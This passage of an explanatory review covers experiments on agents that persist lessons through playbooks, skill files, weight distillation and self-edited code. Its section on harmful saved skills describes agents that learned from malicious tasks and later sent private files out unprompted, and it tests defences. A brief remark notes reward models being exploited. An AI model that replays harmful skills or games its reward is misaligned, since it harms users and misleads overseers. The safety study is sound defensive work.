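Learning without answers went less well on FiNER, which involves assigning words in financial documents to one of 139 categories. The model scored 70.7% alone, 78.3% with a playbook built from training tasks with answers, and 67.3% when it learned without answers while working through the test. A wrong label doesn't produce an error message as broken code does, so the model had little to help it correct a bad lesson.

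In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) studied agents that attempt each task only once. This is closer to much real work, where an agent can't redo an email it has sent to see if a better version gets a reply. Hu first added a memory to the procedure that writes the playbook, so that it might learn to write better lessons. Neither of two versions reliably beat the ordinary method on AppWorld. With a smaller model, the added memory produced a much longer playbook and worse results.

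Hu then tested the ordinary method on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tools and tasks, and found no consistent improvement over agents that saved nothing. A saved lesson has more chances to help on AppWorld than on Toolathlon, because AppWorld's tasks are related and repeatedly use the same applications.

The benchmark may have been at fault too. Hu examined 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed and found problems with the benchmark in all of them. In 35, the agent had also made a mistake. Because he picked tasks with many failures, these numbers do not show how common such defects are in Toolathlon as a whole. But if a grader is wrong, an agent that learns from its scores may save a lesson to stop doing something that was correct.

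### Rules that an agent has to learn from experience

An experiment can avoid some of this uncertainty by ensuring in advance that experience is useful. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 240 business tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. The tasks are divided into 24 groups, each with its own simulated company or office and invented rules, such as which customers take priority or when an invoice expires. A model can't know these rules beforehand, but each of a group's five training tasks reveals some of them. The group's five test tasks require new combinations of the rules.

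The agent saves what it learns in a single skill file, which a fresh instance loads before the test tasks. Zhou and colleagues varied how much help the agent had while writing the file. In one condition, it saw only the training tasks and could explore the company's systems. In another, it also got scores for three rounds of attempts. In the last condition, it received the correct answers. The table shows average test scores over three runs of each task.

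| Model | No skill file | Tasks only | Tasks and scores | Tasks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.6% | 55.1% | 59.3% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 51.0% | 55.5% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 43.6% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 48.8% |

The "tasks only" column comes close to the control that *Agent Plasticity* lacks. With no feedback on its answers, GPT-5.5 gained 6.4 points, over 40% of the 15.1 points it gained with the correct answers. It could learn where the company kept its records and how to search them without knowing whether its answers were right. The budgets for writing the file were fairly close in these two conditions, at $1.17 and $1.36 per group. Giving GPT-5.5 scores added only two more points, although writing the file then cost $3.08.

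GPT-5.5 also passes a rough equal-budget test, scoring 15 points higher with the skill file at about the same cost per task. It needed fewer steps with the file, so its cost per test task fell from $1.29 to $1.02. Spreading the cost of writing the file over the five test tasks brings that back up to about $1.30. This calculation treats the correct answers as free, but in a real company somebody would have to produce them.

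The average gain is weak evidence of how often skill files help in general. When building the task set, Zhou and colleagues tested each group of tasks with an agent running GPT-5.5 and kept only the groups in which learning from the answers raised its score by about 10 to 30 points. The comparison between columns is more informative, but it may favour the answers column because they used that condition to select the tasks.

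Even in this selected set, a skill file sometimes lowered scores. In a group about court administration, DeepSeek's file raised its score on the training tasks to 73.9%, but on new tasks the agent scored 39.8% with the file and 48.4% without it. Several training answers left out certain fees, and the file listed these as fees never to charge. It recorded what to do in the training cases but omitted the conditions, such as the jurisdiction or the status of the case. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflective Context Learning* that both this sort of overfitting and forgetting come from learning on limited evidence, whether a system stores the result in its weights or in text.

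A smaller experiment tested skill files on businesses other than the ones they came from. With files written from correct answers, five of the six transfers lowered the score, by up to 5.0 points. Files written from the agent's own scored attempts did better. Three of six transfers raised the score, and the largest loss was 1.0 point. The test included only one group for each area of business, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

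According to Singh and colleagues, two other benchmarks from 2026 are designed to measure how well an agent keeps old skills as its environment changes. Neither GDPevo nor *Agent Plasticity* measures this. *Continual Learning Bench* separates an agent's adaptation to one version of an environment from what it retains across versions. *AgentCL* arranges tasks in controlled sequences and measures learning, stable reuse of experience and generalization separately. An agent could do well in 20 rounds of chess and still fail such a test if each new lesson replaced an older one.

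### Writing a skill again or repairing it

When a saved skill isn't good enough, the developer can ask the model to repair it or to write a new one from scratch. A repair can use what went wrong last time. If the model instead writes several independent drafts, one may turn out well by chance and the developer can keep it, which is best-of-N selection applied to skills.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), from three robotics and technology companies, compared the two for robot skills in simulation. A language model with fixed weights writes code that makes a two-armed robot carry out a task on a cluttered table, then runs the code on practice layouts and revises it. The researchers judge each version on hidden layouts and never show the model those results.

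A repair session that started from the previous version and the record of its failures beat a complete rewrite in all eight comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But against the best of several independent drafts, repair won five comparisons and lost three. Equally good methods would give repair five or more wins about 36% of the time. Repair clearly beats one fresh draft, but it may be little better than writing several drafts and reliably choosing the best.

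To learn why repair worked, Bai and colleagues ran more sessions in which the model inherited the old version and could run its own practice, but did not get the usual feedback from the practice layouts. Repair kept most of its advantage over rewriting. Adding the feedback helped a little more in all three comparisons, but three are too few to rule out chance. Most of the benefit apparently came from having existing code to build on, and less from knowing how that code had failed.

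Four of the seven robot tasks produced a total of seven finished skills, five of which needed no repair because their first drafts met the target. The other three tasks produced nothing acceptable in 18 attempts. On the hardest one, the robot completed 78 to 95 of 100 trials, but every version triggered emergency stops, and the researchers allowed no such stops.

The finished skills that Bai and colleagues tested for reuse ran without a language model and succeeded in 148 of 150 trials on new layouts. Each of these first-draft skills cost $4.29 to $8.22 to write, but counting failed attempts at other skills raises the average cost of a finished skill to $55.

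The researchers had to isolate the sessions, because a model with access to the computer's files would otherwise read the work of other sessions. This would let a "fresh" draft reuse an old solution in any comparison between repair and independent drafts.

### Saved skills that carry harm

The same mechanism can preserve bad behaviour. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and save it as the team's standard. The agent turns this into a skill. Weeks later, someone asks for the standard scripts on a new copy of the project, and the agent loads the skill and sends out the private files without being asked to.

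In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 25 sequences of 21 tasks. The first 18 tasks in each sequence alternate between three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones, and the agent updates its skills after every three. The agent then does three harmless tasks in a new session. The software erases everything except the skill library between tasks, so any harm that carries over must come through the library.

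Mao and colleagues combined four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with up to six methods of updating skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 19 loaded one in the new session. In 15 combinations, the agent then did something harmful in that session, though a second judge counted 14. Agents that updated no skills did almost no harm on the same tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

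An unsafe skill does no damage if the agent never loads it. The SkillOpt method wrote very general unsafe skills for the agent OpenClaw, but OpenClaw never loaded them in the new session, so the rate of harm there was zero. Luna's failure to use its chess tools was a weakness, but the same behavior would protect users from a harmful skill.

Ordinary performance measures would have missed the problem, because updating skills helped agents complete more harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations. It also made them complete more malicious tasks in 17. The rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious by design. All four agents also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. With a model that refused more malicious requests, they would have had fewer unsafe successes to save.

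Mao and colleagues propose a defence called SafeEvolve, which checks each skill when the agent writes it, deletes or narrows the unsafe parts, and retires skills that later lead to harm. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, is designed to preserve more of the useful steps. They tested both on OpenClaw against two existing security tools, SecureClaw and ClawKeeper, and against a version of their method that accounts only for usefulness.

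| Defence | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |

SafeEvolve has the lowest rate of harm, but it caused harm in only one fewer run than SecureClaw, out of 150 runs each. SecureClaw, which tightens the agent's security settings according to fixed rules, completed 29 more of the harmless tasks than SafeEvolve. It also did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both harm and harmless tasks completed. The agent loaded an unsafe skill in 8.7% of runs under SafeEvolve, compared with 24.7% under SecureClaw. This difference may matter more if the skill library later moves to an agent without SecureClaw's rules.

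## Experiments on writing temporary gains into the weights

A saved note takes up context every time an agent loads it, and it helps only if the model acts on it. Developers can instead train a gain into the model's weights. They let the model work with extra help, such as an answer key, a judge or a document, and then train it to produce similar results without the help. Researchers call this distillation. To measure how much of the gain has reached the weights, they test the model on new questions without the help.

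### Training on answers that pass a filter

An early version of the filter-and-retrain loop taught a model to reason in writing. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and with training questions that had answers but no explanations:

1. The model reads about ten worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for each training question.
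2. The software keeps the attempts whose final answer matches the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, a new prompt includes the right answer as a hint. If the model now reasons its way to that answer, the software keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything the software kept, and the resulting model returns to step 1.

The hints keep the loop from stalling. Without them, a question the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training data, so progress ends when the model can't solve any new questions. With hints, a single round raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%.

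On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 72.5% after STaR. Fine-tuning it on the answers alone gave 60.0%. The best STaR model had seen the worked examples in its training prompts, but a version trained without them reached 69.9%. Zelikman and colleagues reported the best training round on the same questions they used to track progress, which slightly inflates the result. With 1,221 questions, though, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so chance can't explain the 12.5-point lead over training on answers alone. In school mathematics, the model improved only from 3.1% to 10.7%, and hints added almost no training data.

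The filter checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that reasons soundly about 30 questions and guesses at another 70 will get about 14 of the guesses right. Nearly a third of the accepted reasoning would be worthless. Zelikman and colleagues found accepted explanations that merely restated the question and gave the right option.

### Best-of-N in a single attempt

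In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained models to give the kind of answer that best-of-N would have selected, but on the first attempt. At test time, the trained model doesn't need the extra samples or the judge.

Their method relies on the fact that choosing the better of two answers, each already the better of two, is equivalent to best-of-4. With a perfect judge and training that perfectly imitates best-of-2, the earlier agent that solves 20% of tasks would reach first-attempt success rates of 36%, 59% and 83% over three rounds. The last rate equals the original agent's best-of-8 rate, but each round needs only two samples per prompt for selection.

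The practical version replaces separate rounds with a gradual process. For each prompt, the model in training writes one answer, and a slowly updated copy of it, the anchor, writes two. Training then moves the model toward the better of the anchor's two answers and penalises the model's own answer if it scores below both. Imitation alone can leave the model's answers too spread out, while the penalty alone can narrow them to a few safe ones, so Sessa and colleagues give the two equal weight. The anchor then moves a small step toward the model, which raises the standard for the next batch.

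Scores rose steadily on Google's Gemma models, but they came from the same reward model that guided the training. The rise shows that the weights had absorbed the reward model's preferences, but it doesn't show that people would find the answers better. Google used the method to train Gemma 1.1, whose larger version beat Mistral 7B on safety and on following instructions, but the two models differ in many other ways. Repeating the method can also magnify the reward model's errors. Ten rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-1,024 if each round worked perfectly, and Sessa and colleagues warn that a very large N leads to answers that exploit the reward model.

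### Moving a document into the weights

Context distillation trains the gains from in-context adaptation into the weights, as BOND does with the gains from selection. Suppose the shop's developer gives a model the note about month lengths and collects the patches it writes. The developer then trains the same model on pairs of requests and patches, without the note. If the training works, a fresh instance uses `add_days` without reading the note. An early form of the method removed the need for one fixed prompt, mainly to save computation, and *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) developed it into a general way of learning from instructions, explanations and examples.

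In this form, the model learns only from text it wrote when it had extra information. It gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which lead to situations the training text doesn't cover. Several papers from 2026 address this with on-policy self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own attempts. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this can work without a stronger teacher because a model that can see a worked solution or a failed test may judge an attempt better than it could have written one unaided.

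Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees the question and an expert's demonstration. It goes through the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training shifts the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
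4. At test time the model gets the question alone.

They tested whether the model could absorb facts this way. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended, and generated questions about them. Some were indirect, such as which countries had needed international aid that year. The table gives strict accuracy on the direct questions, where an answer counts as correct only if no details are wrong or missing.

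| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, no article | 0% | 0% |
| Unchanged, with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |
| Trained further on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

Self-distillation kept nearly all of the article's benefit after the article was removed, but did not exceed it. Training on the raw articles mostly failed, so a model that processes a document during training may not be able to use the contents later.

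Self-distillation also works when demonstrations contain only final answers. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, scored 31.2% on medical questions before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on short answers taught it to reason less and lowered its score to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%. However, the teacher has to be good at using demonstrations. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long.

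Some student models began answers with "Based on the text..." even though they had been given no text, because they had learned the phrase from a teacher that had. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this.

These demonstrations came from experts, so the model did not improve purely through its own work. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes related research that comes closer to self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly extracts lessons from an agent's own interactions and distils them into its weights.

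*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. Given a new passage, the model writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on the self-edit, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers train the original model to write more self-edits like those that led to good answers. Fine-tuning on the passage alone gave 33.5% accuracy on such questions, and fine-tuning with SEAL's self-edits gave 47.0%. The weights keep some facts from the passage and a better way of preparing facts for training. SEAL therefore changes part of the improver, which STaR and BOND leave fixed.

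### New abilities or more frequent successes?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers resembles STaR, except that it also learns from failures. The model attempts each problem several times, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (April 2025), Yue and colleagues questioned what reinforcement learning adds. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up when both had many attempts. This suggests that training made existing successes more frequent without making new problems solvable.

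A hypothetical example shows how the lines can cross. Suppose the original model can solve 80% of the problems in a set, with a 5% chance of solving each of them per attempt. Training raises that chance to 80% on three quarters of those problems and reduces it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 48% |
| 8 | 27% | 60% |
| 32 | 65% | 60% |
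| 128 | 80% | 60% |

The next month, researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL*, arguing that earlier training runs had been too short. After longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

Both groups may be right. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it will almost always appear unable to solve it in a test with 256 attempts, but a long training run may include enough attempts to produce a success and reinforce it. Whether the ability is "new" then depends on how many failed attempts count as proof that the original model lacked it.

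In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues objected to this measurement because a model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach a short numerical answer by luck. When they required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, trained models kept their lead at large k.

Shenfeld and colleagues used the same kind of test on self-distillation in January 2026, with up to 128 attempts. Their model beat the original by a similar margin across that range, which is good evidence that changing the weights can do more than repeat the model's usual successes. But their model learned from expert demonstrations, which contain far more information than a verdict of right or wrong, so the result doesn't settle the argument about reinforcement learning.

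Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, higher accuracy at a single attempt is a lasting gain. In the example above, a fresh instance solves 48% of problems at its first attempt, up from 4%, without a judge or saved text. An improvement can be persistent even when the old model could have solved the same problems with enough attempts.

The gain is larger on tasks with many steps. If an agent must get ten steps right in a row, and training raises its success rate per step from 60% to 90%, its chance of finishing rises from 0.6% to 35%. Without the training, the agent would need about 114 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, plus a judge that could recognise it. Many tasks, such as sending an email, don't allow that many attempts.

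The losses also persist. In the example, the updated model can't solve a quarter of the problems that the original could, even with retries. A developer with an exact checker and money for 128 attempts per problem would do better to keep the old weights.

### Forgetting, narrowing and collapse

A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite something old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's explanatory article *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it also affects large language models.

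Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill faded soon after training on the next one began. With self-distillation, the model largely kept all three but still lost some of its older abilities. Self-distillation probably preserves more because a teacher made from the model itself requires smaller changes. On a tool-use task, the fine-tuned model's outputs were, on geometric average, about 3.5 times as likely under that model as under the original. For the teacher's outputs, the same ratio was only about two.

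Training can also make a model's answers more alike, even without a judge. If a solution appears in 1% of a model's answers, a sample of 100 answers will miss it 37% of the time. A model that perfectly imitates a sample without the solution will never produce it in later rounds.

In the retry experiments with Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning caused a similar narrowing, leaving the model prone to repeat its failures. *EpiCaR* (2026) warns that STaR also often severely worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

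The most serious failure occurs when nothing outside the model checks its judgments. Zelikman and colleagues suggested that STaR might work without an answer key by using the model's majority answer instead. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. The developer takes the majority answer from three attempts and trains the model to imitate it perfectly. Over five rounds, the share of right answers falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and 3%. If the model had started at 60%, the same procedure would have raised the share to 97%.

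A developer who looked only at average accuracy could easily miss the damage. If 70% of questions start at 60% accuracy and the rest at 40%, the average rises from 54% to 69% over the five rounds. But the model almost stops giving the right answer to the 30% that started at 40%, and it becomes more confident about all of them.

Training can collapse even with an answer key if only the final answers are checked. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied answers to get more training data, more of the correct answers came with bad reasoning. On arithmetic problems, the model's written working gradually became nonsense, and the model stopped improving.

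The size of each update matters too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a small model as its tasks changed. With large training steps, some versions gave the most common answer to every question, and the researchers had to reduce the step size. Reinforcement learning did badly at predicting from company reports whether share prices would rise or fall, because luck affects prices so much that the reward often favoured a poor prediction.

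### Must the weights change at all?

These risks raise the question of whether an agent could learn a job through its context instead. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues against this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, but first sets out the case for it. In that case, a new employee may need six months to become productive, so if a model could keep six months of work in its context and learn from it well, it wouldn't need new weights.

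Current context windows are too short to hold six months of an agent's work. The longest hold one to two million tokens, according to Transformer. An agent that took in 200,000 tokens per working day would fill a two-million-token window in ten working days, and six months would require about 25 million tokens. Patel acknowledges that windows could grow a great deal.

He objects that storing everything doesn't scale as an agent learns from more users, and that compressing experience helps a learner generalise. He supports the second point mainly by comparison with human memory, which is suggestive but weak evidence about language models. He also estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computation goes to serving users, and considers it a waste that models learn nothing from it. That overstates the loss somewhat, because saved notes and skills can carry lessons to fresh instances without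 training. But a change to the weights would reach every user of the model, not only the agents that load the notes.

Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. It is unclear from either remark whether the learning would take place in the context or in the weights. Patel quotes Amodei as suggesting that models get worse with long contexts because developers may train them on shorter ones. If so, longer training examples might fix part of the problem.

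Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI defends the scaling view more directly. He expects larger versions of current systems to become indistinguishable from systems that learn as people do.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests parts of this dispute, mainly using Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning turned off. Some of the paper's eight methods rewrite a prompt or playbook, and others train the weights.

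The model learned three new kinds of task in sequence, first tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the best version, improved performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain once it began rewriting the prompt for biology. A version of self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three tasks. This result favours changing the weights over keeping a single prompt without access to earlier training examples, which is how GEPA was run. The experiment did not test a scaffold that saves three prompts and loads the right one for each task.

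The researchers trained the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested it on both these and unchanged facts. In the main experiment, self-distillation appeared to halve the model's score on the unchanged facts. Many of the supposed changes were reformatting or other edits with nothing to learn. After the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for partly correct answers, self-distillation no longer lowered that score, but it didn't teach the model the new facts either. Two methods that learn by comparing the model's own attempts did slightly better. One scored 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the model before training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

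This seems to conflict with the 89% that Shenfeld and colleagues reported for facts about disasters. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. The Wikipedia test allowed about 16 updates on 500 bare facts per stage, while Shenfeld and colleagues built a set of questions and answers about five times as long as the articles. A model may need to be trained on a fact in many forms before it can use it, whereas it can use a fact stated in its context immediately.

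In the share-price task, the model had to learn weak patterns from successive years of company reports. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years, while the prompt methods got worse. However, the last test had only one future year left, with 50 reports. The standard error is about 7 points, so the lead over guessing is suggestive at best.

Agents worked in a simulated Gmail account on jobs in which each step depended on the one before. For example, an agent might create a label, rename it and then apply it to a message. A playbook raised Qwen-32B's success on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5% without changing its weights. Fine-tuning raised the smaller Qwen-8B's success from zero to 40.0%, but the training data came from a stronger agent's successful runs. Both approaches helped at every job length, but both agents still rarely finished ten-step jobs.

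The paper concludes that prompt methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. Its experiments support this for the prompt methods it tried. They don't test the stronger claim that Patel describes, because no version of the model kept its whole history in a long context and read it. Two of the eight methods compress or temporarily absorb context instead. Most of the results also come from one small model, and larger models may use a long history much better.

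If models get better at learning from long contexts, both in-context adaptation and self-distillation will improve. Self-distillation depends on a teacher that learns well from its context, which is why it worked better with larger models. A model that could learn a job from six months of records in its context would also be a better teacher for training its own weights.

The choice also depends on how long a lesson should last and how easy it is to undo. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes weight updates as more stable and scaffold updates as easier to reverse. A price list that changes every week belongs in a file, while a skill the agent needs on almost every task is a better candidate for training. Transformer points out that frozen weights also protect a model from malicious users, who could teach it to behave badly toward everyone else if every conversation changed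 the weights.

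## Experiments on agents that edit their own code

Besides changing the playbook it reads, a coding agent can edit the program it runs on, including its tools, its prompts and the code that controls when it retries. The edited agent may then make the next round of edits, so an agent that gets better at editing could improve faster over time. Experiments give good evidence that such agents can improve on new tasks, but much weaker evidence that they get better at improving themselves.

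### Testing edits instead of proving them

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2007. It rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. (They are not the Zhang and Hu of the playbook experiments.)

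Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The weights stay fixed. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and repeats four steps:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
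3. The software tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds over about two weeks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks in Python projects. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the success rate from 14.2% to 30.7%.

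Some edits were simple conveniences, such as letting the agent replace part of a file instead of the whole file. Others built normally temporary techniques into the agent. One edit made it attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt, so every new instance started with a best-of-N procedure that the original lacked. The procedure is a persistent change, but some of its benefit may come from the extra attempts. Comparing the edited and original agents on equal budgets would show how much.

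The loop resembles best-of-N selection over programs, except that a selected version becomes the parent of later ones. Best-of-80 would make 80 separate edits to the original agent and keep the best result. If each edit adds one feature and a useful feature raises the score by five points, best-of-80 can gain at most five points, while a line of six useful edits in the archive can gain 30. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only the top scorer would have abandoned that line.

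Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always edited the latest working version, and a bad edit made later progress harder. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks.

The 50.0% comes from tasks that the search used to choose among agents, which tends to inflate the best agent's score. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks in the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark. Testing agents on a benchmark they did not evolve on gives better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the original agent's score and nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. Even with 200 tasks, the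 most that Zhang and colleagues used for SWE-bench, this gain is about one standard error.

The edits also helped models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the search had used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the original solved 23.0% and the evolved one 33.0%.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes two later systems that build on similar ideas. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, because a mediocre agent may lead to excellent later versions. Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while it works on a task. Those edits count as persistent only if they survive the reset before the next task.

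### Tasks gained and tasks lost

An agent's average score can rise while it loses the ability to do some tasks. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in sixteen evolved agents, one for each combination of four methods of evolving a scaffold, two starting scaffolds and two benchmarks. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4. The methods could change the source code of one scaffold, MiniSWE, but only outer parts of the other, OpenAI's Codex, such as prompts, skills and configuration. The benchmarks were τ³-Banking, with 97 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2, with 89 tasks done in a computer terminal.

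The original and evolved agents attempted every task eight times. Wang and colleagues measured reliability, the share of all attempts that succeeded, and coverage, the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once. Reliability rose for eleven of the sixteen evolved agents and coverage for ten. But all sixteen failed every attempt at some tasks that the original had solved, while solving some that it had not. For example, one agent's reliability on the banking tasks rose from 27.4% to 32.6%. It solved thirteen tasks that the original had not but no longer solved ten that the original had, so its coverage rose by three tasks.

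Some turnover in which tasks are solved would appear even if an agent had not changed. An agent that solves a task on 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. In a comparison of two identical agents, about a quarter of such tasks would therefore look newly gained and another quarter newly lost. Large changes in the number of successes are more informative. Wang and colleagues examined the logs for 22 large changes, 13 rises and nine falls. Seven of the rises involved better handling of files and of steps that depend on each other. Four of the falls involved exact details, such as a date or a condition attached to a banking product.

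Each benchmark also had test tasks that were not used during evolution. Reliability on those tasks rose for ten of the sixteen agents. Two methods, AHE and Hyperagents, mainly re-engineer the agent, and they raised reliability in seven of eight cases. The other two, A-Evolve and GEPA, turn feedback into reusable lessons, and all four of their Codex agents became less reliable.

Eight of the eleven agents with better reliability cost more per attempt, but the higher price can still be worth paying. On the banking tasks, the version of MiniSWE evolved by AHE covered 56.7% of tasks in four attempts, while the original covered 54.6% in eight and cost more in total. That result doesn't seem to be general, since Wang and colleagues cite separate work in which evolving a scaffold did not consistently beat spending a comparable budget on test-time computation.

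They also applied the same editing process to agents from four pools. The highest-scoring agent did not lead to the largest average improvement in any pool. This supports keeping an archive of possible parents and suggests that an agent's score is a poor guide to how much further it can improve.

### When a change is safe to adopt

A developer who tests an edit only on the tasks that prompted it will miss the losses. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a condition under which the gains must outweigh them. Let *Z* be the agent's current failure rate, and let *L* be what the change adds to the overall score through tasks the agent used to fail. Let δ be the most that its performance on previously successful tasks shifts on average, counting both rises and falls. The overall gain is then at least

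*L* − (1 − *Z*)δ

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks and a change fixes a quarter of those, so *L* is 10 points. If performance on the other 60% shifts by at most 10 points on average, the agent loses at most 6 points there, and its overall score rises by at least 4.

In practice the developer can only estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks, so Cai and colleagues propose a rule that reduces the estimated gain by a margin of error, increases the possible loss by similar margins, and accepts a change only if the gain still exceeds the loss. In the example, margins of 3 points give 10 − 3 − 0.63 × 13, or about −1.2 points, and the rule rejects the change. Margins of 1 point give 10 − 1 − 0.61 × 11, or about 2.3 points, and the rule accepts it. Reducing the margins from 3 points to 1 takes roughly nine times as many test tasks.

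A rule this cautious will reject many changes that would have helped. It treats every shift on previously successful tasks as a possible loss, even when the agent becomes more reliable on tasks it had solved only sometimes. For tasks scored as pass or fail, with δ at 10 points and a total error allowance of 5 points, the rule also cannot accept any change once the agent succeeds about 86% of the time. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that uses evidence about each candidate's own losses and can accept changes beyond this limit. When Wang and colleagues replayed past decisions, they also found that stricter acceptance could discard useful versions.

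If a loop stops accepting changes, the agent may no longer be proposing improvements, or the tests may be too small to detect them. In the first case, the best-of-N formula gives an upper limit on success. If 5% of an agent's proposals meet the target, a batch of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one that does, and no acceptance rule can succeed more often than that. Cai and colleagues recommend collecting more data on the candidates to identify the cause.

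They also construct a case in which the first change makes the agent better at its tasks but leaves it unable to produce another qualifying change.

### Why one run cannot show a better improver

Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine on the assumption that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks will also be better at editing itself, since editing itself is a coding task. This is plausible, but a rising benchmark score doesn't test it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng explain why with an example of two agents, A and B, that both score zero. B is easier to improve, so the old and new improvers would each add 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If, in a single run, the old improver works on A and the new one works on B, the new one produces a larger gain even though the two are equally good.

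| | Gain when it edits A | Gain when it edits B |
|---|---|---|
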